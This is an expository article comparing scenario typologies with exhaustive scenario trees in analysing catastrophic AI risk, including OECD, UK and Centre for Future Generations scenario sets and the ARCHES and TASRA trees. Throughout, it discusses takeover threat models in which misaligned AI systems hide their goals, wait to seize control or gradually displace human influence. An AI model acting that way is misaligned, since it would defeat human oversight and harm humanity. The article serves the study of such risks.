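# Scenario typologies and exhaustive scenario trees in the analysis of advanced AI risk

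## What a scenario typology and a scenario tree are

Advanced AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe, so analysts who study that danger have no accident statistics and reason about possible futures instead. A *scenario* is a description of one way events could unfold, specific enough to reason about. A *scenario typology* is a list of a few named kinds of scenario. An *enumerated scenario tree* divides the possibilities step by step until every future has exactly one place. The two can look alike on a slide, but the difference matters when someone assigns probabilities to the items and adds them up.

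In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected more than 400 full and partial definitions of "scenario" from the planning literature. They found more agreement than scholars' decades of complaints about confusion over the term would suggest. They synthesized the definitions to describe a scenario as a story about the future and the external forces at work in it. The story should be possible and plausible, and it belongs to a set whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. The set does not have to cover every case.

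Three more terms are common in the AI literature. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers or operators meant it to have. An *AI takeover* is an event in which AI systems gain control over the world and people cannot regain it. Koessler and Schuett (2023) connect misalignment to takeover in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, where they say that a highly capable system that seeks power and resources might eventually take control and sideline human concerns.

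### The same futures, laid out twice

Suppose an analyst wants to think about the next 30 years and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Koessler and Schuett define as AI that performs as well as or better than humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. A small typology might have four named types:

- *Takeover*: somebody builds a misaligned AGI, and it takes control from people for good.
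- *Engineered pandemic*: a small group uses an AI system to design a pathogen that ends civilisation.
- *Managed transition*: AGI arrives, and companies and governments keep it under control.
- *Plateau*: AI progress stalls short of AGI.

These types overlap. If progress stalled short of AGI and a terrorist group used the existing systems to design its pathogen, that future would be both a plateau and an engineered pandemic. The list also has gaps. If two states fought a nuclear war over who gets AGI first, none of the four names would fit very well. Overlaps and gaps are acceptable in a typology because its purpose is to make a few futures vivid enough to think about.

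The analyst builds a tree on the same subject by asking two yes/no questions about every possible future. Does anyone build AGI within 30 years? Does an existential catastrophe happen within the same 30 years?

| AGI within 30 years? | Existential catastrophe within 30 years? | Leaf | Named types that land here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A | Takeover; engineered pandemic, if AGI arrives in the period |
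| Yes | No | B | Managed transition |
| No | Yes | C | Engineered pandemic, if AGI does not arrive |
| No | No | D | Plateau, if no existential catastrophe follows |

Each end point of the tree is a *leaf*, which represents a class of futures. The four leaves are *exhaustive*, meaning they cover every possible future, and *mutually exclusive*, meaning no future belongs to more than one. The *root outcome* is the event whose probability or causes the analyst wants to find, here an existential catastrophe within 30 years. It happens only in leaves A and C, so its probability is the sum of theirs. Adding the probabilities of the named types that include a catastrophe would not work, because it could count some futures twice and leave others out.

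The war over AGI now has a place as well. If AGI arrives within the period, the war belongs in leaf A when it permanently destroys humanity's prospects and in leaf B when it does not. Leaf B therefore holds both the well-managed future and one in which a nuclear war kills hundreds of millions of people and the survivors rebuild. Two yes/no questions are enough to cover every scenario because "no" covers whatever "yes" leaves out, but the resulting classes are very coarse.

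An analyst who wants to know how the catastrophe in leaf A comes about has to split that leaf by cause, say into takeover and engineered pandemic. The split is no longer exhaustive, since other causes exist. A third branch for "all other causes" repairs it. This is a *residual branch*, the place for everything that no other branch names. (The analyst also needs a rule for a catastrophe with two causes, or the branches will overlap again.)

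### Risk as a set of triplets

Why insist on covering everything? The clearest answer comes from a definition of risk that predates the AI debate by decades. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ identifies a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

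R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Two details of the definition matter for AI. First, Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" to mean a degree of belief and "frequency" to mean what one would count in repeated trials. The definition therefore applies to events that can happen only once, such as a mission to Mars, an example Kaplan gives in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997). Second, each of their scenarios is a category. "Pipe break" includes breaks of many kinds and sizes, much as a leaf of a scenario tree includes many futures. A category can have a probability worth estimating, even though a fully detailed story about the next 30 years has a probability close to zero.

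Kaplan and Garrick order the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst. This gives a *risk curve*, which shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. They reject the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it assigns the same risk to a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance whenever the products match.

Leaving a scenario off the list makes the curve too low. Suppose an analyst lists three mutually exclusive scenarios: a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a thousand people, a 2% chance of one that kills a million, and a 1% chance of human extinction. The curve then shows a 13% chance of at least a thousand deaths, a 3% chance of at least a million, and a 1% chance of extinction. If a colleague then identifies a second, separate route to extinction, also with a probability of 1%, the figures rise to 14%, 4%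 and 2%. The original curve was too low at every point, and its figure for extinction was half what it should have been. Had the analyst overlooked a small disaster instead, only the low-damage end of the curve would have changed. Omitting an extinction scenario causes the largest proportional error at the catastrophic end, which is the part that analysts of existential risk care about.

If the risk is the set of scenarios, leaving one out describes a different and usually smaller risk. Double counting overstates the risk, so a footnote in the 1981 paper specifies mutually exclusive categories. Kaplan later added a small "c", for "complete", after the bracket of the formula, but immediately relaxed this to all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones". He also added a scenario S₀, in which everything goes as planned, and advised analysts to write it down first.

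Critics of an early reactor study had questioned why anyone should trust its results, since the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that any analysis leaves scenarios out, but they did not accept that this counts against reactors in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They made the list logically complete by adding a category called "other" for everything the analyst has not thought of. This is an older name for the residual branch. They thought that evidence could determine its probability just as for any other category, though whether anyone can estimate it well remains in dispute.

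### Event trees, fault trees and scenario trees

Risk analysts in engineering draw two kinds of tree that differ somewhat from the kind in the table above. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary illustrates both with a parachute jump.

An *event tree* starts with an event and traces what may happen next. For a skydiver, the starting event is the jump, and the tree branches on whether the main chute works and, if it fails, whether the reserve chute works. The jumper survives on two of the three resulting paths and dies on the third, where both chutes fail. A *fault tree* starts with a failure, such as "reserve chute fails", and works back to possible causes, such as a tangled chute, a broken rip cord or a dead battery. The connectors AND and OR show which causes must occur together and which suffice alone. According to NRC's *Fault tree*, a short online definition, the analyst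 keeps tracing causes until failure-rate data are available for the part or operator action. A fault tree for an AI takeover may never reach causes with such data.

*Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984) warned that people sometimes treat the two as equivalent. Fault trees show relationships among events, while event trees show sequences linked by conditional probabilities (the probability of each step given the steps before it). Kaplan distinguishes them by direction, with event trees going out from an initiating event and fault trees coming in to an end state.

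The entries in a fault tree need not be mutually exclusive. The rip cord may break and the battery may be dead on the same jump, so adding the two probabilities counts that jump twice. Likewise, a single AI takeover could involve both a company that skipped its safety tests and a system that hid its goals. A fault tree is useful for finding out what to prevent, but it does not divide the future into separate scenarios.

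Event trees come closer to the enumerated kind. The paths from one starting event are mutually exclusive, and they cover every possible outcome for the two chutes. But they cover only what follows the jump, so they leave out a passenger who dies when the plane crashes on take-off. A reactor has many possible initiating events, each with its own tree, and Kaplan notes that branches from different trees can reach the same end state. Any total over those trees is only as complete as the list of initiating events.

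An enumerated scenario tree starts with no such condition, because its first question applies to every possible future, including those in which nothing goes wrong. Its questions also need not be in chronological order. Two analysts may still build quite different trees. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) observe in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* that different methods of finding scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem.

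### Two lineages

Typologies and trees descend from separate professions. Scenario planning began in Cold War defence analysis. According to the management magazine strategy+business, its origins go back to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The name came from show business. In one account that Spaniol and Rowland retell, the humorist Leo Rosten proposed "scenario" because the newer word "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. Another portrait they cite describes Kahn dividing the possibility of war into sections, contingencies and sub-contingencies, which sounds much like a tree.

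The oil company Shell brought scenarios into business. By mid-1971, according to Harvard Business Review (2013), two of its planners had sent the first oil-price scenarios to senior executives, and around this time Pierre Wack joined the work. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) reports that Wack objected to forecasts because they tend to fail when a company needs them most, in a major shift that makes whole strategies obsolete. Shell's planners therefore gave executives several alternative futures to consider. This work gave rise to the intuitive logics school, which judges a scenario by its plausibility rather than its probability, which is a concern of other schools.

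The purpose of scenario trees in nuclear engineering was to estimate probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose critics Kaplan and Garrick answered, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry adopted probabilistic risk assessment only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. NASA had tried a similar calculation earlier, but the resulting probability of mission success was unacceptably low, which discouraged the agency from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

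Both traditions have since reached AI. On the planning side, Koessler and Schuett recommend scenario analysis, and strongly recommend risk typologies, to companies trying to build AGI. They point to typologies of existential risk from AI by Clarke and by researchers at Google DeepMind. On the engineering side, Barrett and Baum applied fault trees and event trees in 2017 to a takeover by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Koessler and Schuett think fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve interacting political and economic forces as well as failures of individual components.

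Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues find that work on catastrophic AI scenarios remains mostly qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities or comparing scenarios. They also find that classical risk assessment provides probabilities but relies on analysts identifying in advance the ways a system may fail, which suits general-purpose AI systems poorly. In one adaptation they describe, by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors trace causal paths forward from a system's characteristics and backward from the possible harms, then report the risk in broad bands rather than exact probabilities.

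## Building a typology of scenario types

Building a typology requires deciding what separates one type from the next. Analysts of advanced AI have varied a single feature of the future, crossed two features, grouped already published scenarios, and sorted dangers by their causes. This choice determines which futures get a name, and analysts usually make it before anyone has debated how likely those futures are.

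### One dimension

A *dimension* is a feature of the future that can take several values, such as the speed of AI progress. The simplest typology takes one dimension, picks a few of its values, and describes a scenario for each. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), the economist Anton Korinek uses the time until AGI. In his first scenario, AI works much like earlier technologies and business carries on as usual. In the second, AGI arrives in 20 years, and in the third, in five. He then considers what each scenario would mean for output and wages.

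Korinek chose three points on a continuous timeline, so some outcomes, such as AGI in ten years, fall between them. These gaps matter little to a policymaker who wants to know whether a tax system would survive both a slow and a fast arrival. But because of them, the probabilities of the three scenarios need not add up to 100%.

The OECD's official scenarios also use one dimension. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four classes of scenario, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. They scored each class from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, from language to robotics, with 5 meaning roughly human level. They found the evidence too weak to rule out any class, and they assigned no probabilities.

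This comes close to covering every case, since progress must follow some course, but it has no class for AI getting worse, as might happen if a war destroyed the chip factories. The weaker point is the assumption that all nine abilities keep improving at their present relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues loosen this assumption by adding two variants to each class. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", for example, progress has largely stalled, but systems get better at coding and mathematics without learning to chain tasks together. The variants add dimensions, but nobody has systematically combined these with the first, so the eight variants are examples rather than a full set.

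A set like this can also go out of date very quickly. For the stalled class, Hobbs and colleagues estimate that AI systems in 2030 will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert four hours, double the level they took as current. But the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites a figure of 12 hours as of February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. The figure comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. On that measure, the stalled scenario was already out of date when it was published. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and the measure covers only software work, but anyone using the OECD set today should raise its lower end.

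### Two dimensions

An analyst who takes two dimensions and allows two values for each gets a grid of four cells, with a story for each cell. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) crosses the advance of AI with the readiness of the workforce to get four futures for jobs in 2030. Corporate strategy chiefs and other experts in the Forum's networks supplied the views behind these futures (World Economic Forum, *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*), so the two dimensions are ones that matter to companies.

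A grid with no empty cells can still be incomplete if its values are loosely defined. Workforce readiness, for example, is a matter of degree, so a country where half the workers have retrained has no obvious cell. A grid also doesn't distinguish between scenarios that differ only in factors left off its axes. A war over Taiwan would transform the job market of 2030, and it could happen in any of the Forum's four cells.

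### The five scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations

*The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents a more ambitious set of scenarios and introduces two variables. The first is speed, meaning whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards autonomous, general-purpose agents or progress levels off. The second is concentration, meaning whether a single dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced AI. The Centre describes five scenarios, one more than the four possible combinations of these values, and each splits into two endings.

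| Scenario | Yearly growth in training compute | Who builds the most advanced AI | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5× | Many developers, with open models in wide use | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | 3× | A handful of American companies | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | 3.25× | Companies working under international agreements | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
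| Arms race | 3.25× | An American and a Chinese project, both state-backed | Hot war; Multipolar world |
| Take-off | 3.5× | Rival American and Chinese companies | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

*Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The Centre for Future Generations picked the growth factors to match the five stories, and it assumes that growth slows over time in all of them.

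There is a fifth scenario because the fast half of the grid has two cells but contains three scenarios. AI speeds up its own development in Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, so all three belong in that half, and at least two must share a cell wherever the analyst draws the line between centralised and decentralised. Diplomacy differs from Arms race mainly in whether governments cooperate, which is a third dimension that the grid does not show.

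The two variables, speed and concentration, seem to serve more as a guide for readers than as the method that produced the scenarios. According to the Centre for Future Generations, its staff began with 25 parameters and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. They turned each into a yes/no question, such as whether AI research is automated, whether there is a binding multilateral safety agreement, or whether anyone can download the weights of a very powerful model (the trained numbers that make it work). Nine questions give 512 combinations. The staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten narratives, and revised these with comments from 20 experts, none of them chosen from industry. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) plot the finished scenarios on axes for the two variables, but they admit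 that the axes are "not precisely defined" and the positions approximate.

The endings add more dimensions. Plateau's endings depend on the result of one enormous training run by a fictional company, FrontierAI. In A bright winter, the run disappoints and investors leave. In Decentralised mayhem, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model openly, and outsiders strip away its safeguards. One ending of the slowest scenario therefore depends on a jump in capability. Take-off's endings depend on whether the AI systems that run the economy by 2030 tolerate people or have been waiting to seize control. Arms race has two endings because the drafters had assumed that escalating competition would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers suggested a long, wary standoff instead.

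Some combinations have no story, most noticeably in the centralised half of the grid. Taken literally, "centralised" means one dominant actor, but none of the ten endings centres on a company or government that gets self-improving AI well before everyone else and keeps its lead. The Big AI scenario has five leading firms. The Loss of control scenario ends with a single ruler, but it is an AI system that quarrelling AI systems build as a compromise, and no human group becomes dominant. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the lone winner one of the standard worries in this field, so its absence is odd.

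The Centre documents several of its exclusions, which most typologies fail to do. It dropped scenarios with an arms race but no automated AI research as unrealistic. It also dropped the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A policymaker deciding whether to ban open models might reasonably want to see the harmless case too. One scenario in the final set, A bright winter, comes close to that case, with popular open models and no disaster. The story does not make clear whether any of those models is big enough to count as powerful by the Centre's definition.

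A third exclusion seems to be a mistake. In the absence of a multilateral agreement, the Centre ruled out any future in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but they are compatible if it is Chinese. If a Chinese developer were two years ahead, for example, the American lead would be negative, and so less than a year. As the definitions are written, the filter removes every future in which a Chinese developer leads by at least a year and there is no multilateral agreement.

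The Centre considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. That was wise, because likelihoods assigned only to the scenarios in a set cannot account for plausible futures left out as less useful to discuss.

### Official sets with more dimensions

The UK Government Office for Science took this approach further in 2023, when it built its first set of scenarios with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each had two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, giving 32 combinations. After they removed the combinations that made no sense, 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

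The June 2026 update keeps this framework but makes labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, on the grounds that how widely people use AI and what it does to jobs are different questions. Each of the five scenarios (Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) now has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 15,625 possible profiles, so five scenarios inevitably leave large gaps. One gap, which the Office itself points out, is that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI means more adoption, although laws, costs or public distrust could keep very capable systems out of use.

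Even the lowest capability score in the British set represents AI substantially better than that of 2026, so the set includes no stall in progress. The OECD paper, published four months earlier, includes a possible plateau at roughly the level of 2025. An official who read only the British paper would not plan for that possibility.

A third official publication, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, comes from an expert group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It drew on the OECD's four classes, according to a notice in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The influence also ran the other way, as Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the safety report's writing team for their input and list Bengio as a contributing expert.

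All three sets of scenarios run from some kind of slowdown to some kind of take-off, but this agreement is weaker evidence about the range of possible futures than it would be if the teams had worked independently. Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD scenarios, also gave the Centre for Future Generations feedback on its scenarios, and the Centre cites the first British set as support for its choice of method.

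### Grouping stories that already exist

By 2021, researchers had published many stories about AI takeover, and readers had trouble telling them apart. Clarke and Martin tried to fix this in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021) by comparing seven of the stories on three main variables: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow over time, whether one system takes over or many do, and what kind of misalignment causes the takeover. At one end is "Brain-in-a-box", in which a single system improves very fast and overpowers everyone. In the much slower "Production Web", automated companies come to run the economy for purposes that no longer serve people, and nobody can stop them.

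Clarke and Martin's typology draws on stories that have already been written down. Several of the seven stories are about slow takeovers by many systems, probably because researchers found those interesting at the time, so their number shouldn't be read as a sign of likelihood. Kilian and colleagues avoided this dependence on published stories by starting from combinations of conditions and reducing them to a few clusters. Clarke and Martin's vocabulary is still useful, because two people who disagree about takeover can use it to find out whether they disagree about its speed or about the number of systems involved.

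A takeover list has an obvious limit: the AI systems have to take over. People could also ruin the future with AI that does exactly what they tell it to. The companion typology for these cases is by Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI. It has four classes:

- *War*: AI causes or worsens a conflict that ends in global catastrophe or extinction.
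- *Totalitarianism*: AI helps people with a bad value system gain lasting control over most or all of humanity.
- *Decay*: AI makes civilisation fragile, through failing infrastructure, unrest, misinformation or cheap and terrible weapons.
- *Non-anthropocentric disasters*: the future looks acceptable on the surface but loses most of its possible value, for example because conscious AI systems suffer in it.

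Martin drew some of these classes from an earlier survey, which had asked researchers to divide their probability among five named scenarios (three of takeover, one of war and one of misuse) and a sixth option called "Other". The median answer for "Other" was 20%. The respondents were far from sure of their answers (their median confidence was 2 out of 7), but they evidently did not think the five named scenarios covered the subject. Martin read what they had written under "Other" and built new classes from it, including Totalitarianism and much of Decay. This is an easy and sensible way to improve a typology, and more people should copy it by offering an "Other" option, asking respondents to explain what they put in it, and turning the common answers into types.

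Martin also wrote a short series of questions to sort any non-takeover catastrophe into a class. If humanity goes extinct because of weapons used in an AI-driven war, the case is War. If it goes extinct because of weapons used in some other setting, or a general fragility caused by AI, the case is Decay. If humanity survives but a stable social order permanently holds it back, the case is Totalitarianism when that order is visibly horrible and a non-anthropocentric disaster when it is not.

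This is halfway to a scenario tree, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose an AI-driven war kills most people and the survivors never rebuild. They are not extinct, and no stable order holds them back, so the questions don't classify this outcome, even though Martin's description of War includes global catastrophes short of extinction. The distinction from the takeover list is also unclear. Martin leaves out catastrophes in which AI systems act clearly and directly against their operators. But in one of the stories that Clarke and Martin class as takeover, the first half of Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), there is no open revolt. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people slowly lose their influence over events. This story closely resembles "Misaligned Metrics", one of the Decay stories, in which everyone rushes profitable but unreliable systems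 into use until society can no longer govern itself.

Martin gives each story two ratings from 1 to 10, which he says rest on initial intuition: how likely it is, and how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe. He ranks war as the biggest threat, Decay as plausible but less likely to cause such a catastrophe, and totalitarianism as severe but improbable. He puts question marks for the non-anthropocentric class. I would treat the ranking as a suggestion about where to look first, as he intended.

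### Sorting by cause

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) instead sorts dangers by source. *Malicious use* covers people who deliberately do harm with AI. *AI race* covers competition that pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them. *Organisational risks* are accidents that result from human error and poor safety practice, and *rogue AIs* are systems that people fail to control. Sorting by source is useful in practice because each source suggests its own remedies. Better safety culture, for instance, can help prevent accidents but does not stop terrorists from using AI.

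A near-disaster in the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off scenario is a good test of whether one incident can fall into several of these classes. UnboundAI, a fictional Chinese company, publishes two of its very capable Sage models despite serious internal doubts, because it fears that American firms will otherwise dominate. Terrorists use a copy without safeguards to help design a virus, find a laboratory that makes DNA without screening its orders, and release the virus at an international airport. Quick action stops the outbreak, although a few travellers die.

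This incident counts as malicious use because it involves terrorists. It is also a case of AI race, because UnboundAI released the models to keep up with a rival, and an organisational failure, because the company overrode its own doubts and a laboratory skipped its checks. Only the fourth class does not apply, since the model did what its users asked. Adding up probabilities for the four classes would count this incident three times.

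A tie-breaking rule would stop the double counting. The analyst could classify each incident by who intended the harm, which would make this one malicious use, or by the last safeguard to fail, which would make it organisational. But either rule hides causes that someone may want to act on. A government worried about racing, for example, would no longer find the incident under racing. Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss how their four sources feed into one another, so they do not treat the classes as separate. Their division works well as a checklist of things to prevent, but it cannot serve as the set of branches in a scenario tree.

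### Strengths and failures

Typologies remain in use because they are convenient. A civil servant can remember five scenarios and test a policy against each in an afternoon, without anyone having to agree on probabilities first. According to the Government Office for Science, departments across the British government have used its first set of scenarios to test policies. A rough list takes almost no effort to make, although the official ones took months of work and dozens of experts.

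Adding a type is also easy. The Office wrote Augmented Growth for the 2026 update to better balance risks and opportunities, and it had no probabilities to recalculate. In a tree with probabilities, adding a branch means lowering the probabilities of existing ones.

Types can also overlap over time, because one kind of future can turn into another. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix its scenarios or move from one to another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a gradual loss of human influence that could go on for years until sudden unrest or revolution interrupts it. Classifying that future as "gradual" would misdescribe how it ends.

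Selection is harder to notice. Martin concentrates on scenarios that he rates as both likely and catastrophic, British experts voted for the informative ones, and the Centre for Future Generations set aside harmless open models. These are all sensible ways to choose material for a policy workshop, but they make the share of disasters in a set reflect what its makers wanted to discuss. A set in which half the endings are grim is therefore not evidence that the chance of a grim future is 50%.

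A related habit is to build scenarios only from the ends of each axis, as the first British set did. Extreme scenarios prompt lively discussion and can show that a policy is fragile, but middling outcomes may be more likely and can also cause problems. The scores in the 2026 update can represent these outcomes. Slow Burn, for example, gets a 3 for both access to AI and global cooperation.

The most serious failure happens after publication, when somebody treats the list of scenarios as complete. The Centre for Future Generations does this in a press release headlined *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. The release supports the headline by pointing out that all five scenarios examined involve significant transformation, but the Centre chose those scenarios and could have chosen others. Korinek's first scenario, for example, is business as usual. Comparing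 a list with a wider collection, such as the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from many published frameworks, can reveal missing dangers, but it cannot show that nothing else is possible. The Centre's better argument is that wide adoption of existing AI would change work and culture even without further breakthroughs. That may well be true, but it depends on evidence about existing AI, which the five scenarios don't provide.

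## Building a tree whose branches cover every case

A tree covers every case if each split is between a statement about the future and its negation. This is easy to guarantee, even for a useless tree. Most of the work is in choosing statements that group similar futures and wording them so that everyone reads them the same way.

### Splitting by a statement and its negation

The analyst starts by fixing the root outcome and a *horizon*, the period within which it has to happen. "An existential catastrophe within 30 years" is precise enough if two people who lived through those years would agree on whether one had occurred. She then chooses a statement that is either true or false of every possible future, such as "someone builds AGI within 30 years", and draws one branch for the statement and another for its negation. If a branch is still too coarse, she splits it in the same way with a new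 statement. Finally, she invents some futures that are hard to classify and checks whether each one, traced from the root, ends in exactly one leaf.

This method covers every case. The tree starts as a single branch containing every future. Each split then divides the futures in a branch by whether a statement is true or false of them, so no future can go to both sides or to neither. Every future therefore has exactly one place in the tree, however many splits follow. Martin's questions about catastrophes without a takeover missed some cases because he gave each class its own condition and left no branch for futures that met none of them.

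The proof works only if each statement is either true or false. "AI causes substantial harm" is neither until someone decides how much harm is substantial. A question can also assume something that is false in some scenarios. "Did the developer know that the system was dangerous?" has no good answer if many companies and volunteers each wrote part of the system. The analyst can fix this by first asking whether there was a single developer, which puts the cases without one on a separate branch.

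The number of leaves depends on where the analyst asks each yes-or-no question. Splitting a leaf replaces it with two, so a tree in which each of n questions splits a single leaf has n + 1 leaves. If she asks every question at every leaf, each question doubles the count and the tree has 2ⁿ leaves. Four questions can therefore give from 5 to 16 leaves, and eleven can give from 12 to 2,048. The smallest tree often looks like a ladder, in which "no" leads to a leaf and "yes" leads to the next question. A ladder is easy to draw and remember, but each question applies only to futures with a "yes" to every earlier one, so the order of the questions affects what ends up in each leaf.

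### ARCHES and TASRA

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, built a ladder of this kind around AI developers. They call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. A prepotent technology is misaligned if humans could not survive the conditions it creates. The root outcome is the deployment of misaligned prepotent AI, which can happen if developers deploy a technology that is already unsurvivable or if one already in use becomes so.

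Three years later, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) kept the ladder structure but broadened the root to include any case in which AI technology leads to harm on the scale of a whole society. In the table, some questions are reversed so that "no" always leads to a leaf.

| ARCHES question | Leaf if "no" | TASRA question | Leaf if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was one team primarily responsible for developing the AI? | 1a: uncoordinated development | Is one group primarily accountable for creating the AI? | 1: diffusion of responsibility |
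| Did the team recognise that it would be prepotent? | 1b: unrecognised prepotence | Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2: bigger than expected |
| Did the team recognise that it would be misaligned? | 1c: unrecognised misalignment | Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3: worse than expected |
| Did the team permit the deployment voluntarily? | 1d: involuntary deployment (if "yes", 1e: voluntary deployment) | Did they intend harm? | 4: wilful indifference |
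| | | Were they mainly state actors? | 5: criminal weaponisation (if "yes", 6: state weaponisation) |

The tree in ARCHES has four questions and five leaves, and the tree in TASRA has five questions and six leaves. The first question in each establishes whether there was a single team, because later questions about what "the team" knew make no sense without one. Critch and Krueger give the example of a company whose AI system manages other machine-learning projects online but lacks one key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, the system finds it, and the combination is prepotent. Neither group built the prepotent system alone, so the case belongs in leaf 1a.

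The order of the questions matters a great deal for 1b and 1c. A team that recognises neither the prepotence nor the misalignment of its system is placed in 1b before the question about misalignment comes up. Critch and Krueger expect the two failures to occur together, because a team that underestimates what its system can do will base its safety work on false assumptions. Leaf 1c therefore holds only some of the cases in which a team overlooks misalignment. A funder who used the probability of 1c to decide how much to spend on detecting misalignment would spend too little.

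Besides theft and accidents, involuntary deployment (1d) covers cases where a war or other conflict weakens humanity after the deployment, so that people can no longer survive the effects of a system they could have survived before. An analyst listing ways for AI to go wrong could easily miss this case, because the problem arises outside the AI system, which need not have changed. ARCHES includes it because the root of its tree concerns what humans can survive.

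Still, the five leaves cover every case under the root that Critch and Krueger chose, but no others. They leave out new weapons that people might develop with AI's help, extinctions that humanity could have prevented at every point but never did, and futures in which people survive but never flourish. So the probabilities of the leaves add up to the probability of one kind of deployment, which is lower than the total existential risk from AI.

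Critch and Krueger did not extend the tree to the social conditions that make such a deployment more likely. They list four of these (development races, economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement, and poor public discussion of the danger) and say the list is not exhaustive. They then link these conditions to the tree's branches as causes. Races, for example, raise the risk of 1a, 1b and 1c because competing teams neglect safety. This is a sensible way to combine the two structures, since a short list of yes/no questions about society would not be much use.

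Critch and Russell explain exhaustiveness by comparing their tree with a fault tree, although theirs sorts whole cases instead of combining causes. They give an example of a tree that covers every case but is useless, which sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They based their own questions on accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might help. They argue that an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy was not exhaustive because it assumed that the creators of an AI system share one intention. They describe their Type 1 as a hedge in case the other types leave something out.

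The incident with the released Sage models in the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off scenario fitted three of the four classes that Hendrycks and his co-authors use. If the outbreak had spread and harmed a whole society, it would fit only one class in TASRA, wilful indifference. One company made the models, expected a major impact and had serious doubts about safety, but did not intend harm. TASRA avoids the double counting, but it leaves out the terrorists because all its questions are about the creators.

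Critch and Russell illustrate criminal weaponisation with delivery-drone software that criminals modify so that the drones carry explosives. The company that wrote the software did not intend harm, and the tree assigns unintended harm to wilful indifference or an earlier leaf. The attack therefore counts as criminal weaponisation only if the criminals who modified the software count as its creators. Both readings of "creators" are reasonable, so two analysts could put the same attack in different leaves.

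The latest tree in this line, from Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), narrows the root again, to *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans. It first separates intended from unintended killing, then divides intended killing by whether the intent was that of a state, an institution, individuals or an AI system. Neither ARCHES nor TASRA has a leaf for an AI system's own intent. The tree's five categories overlap, since a state and an AI system might both intend the killing, so an event goes into the first category that fits. A war that states begin and their AI-controlled drones finish thus counts as omnicide by states.

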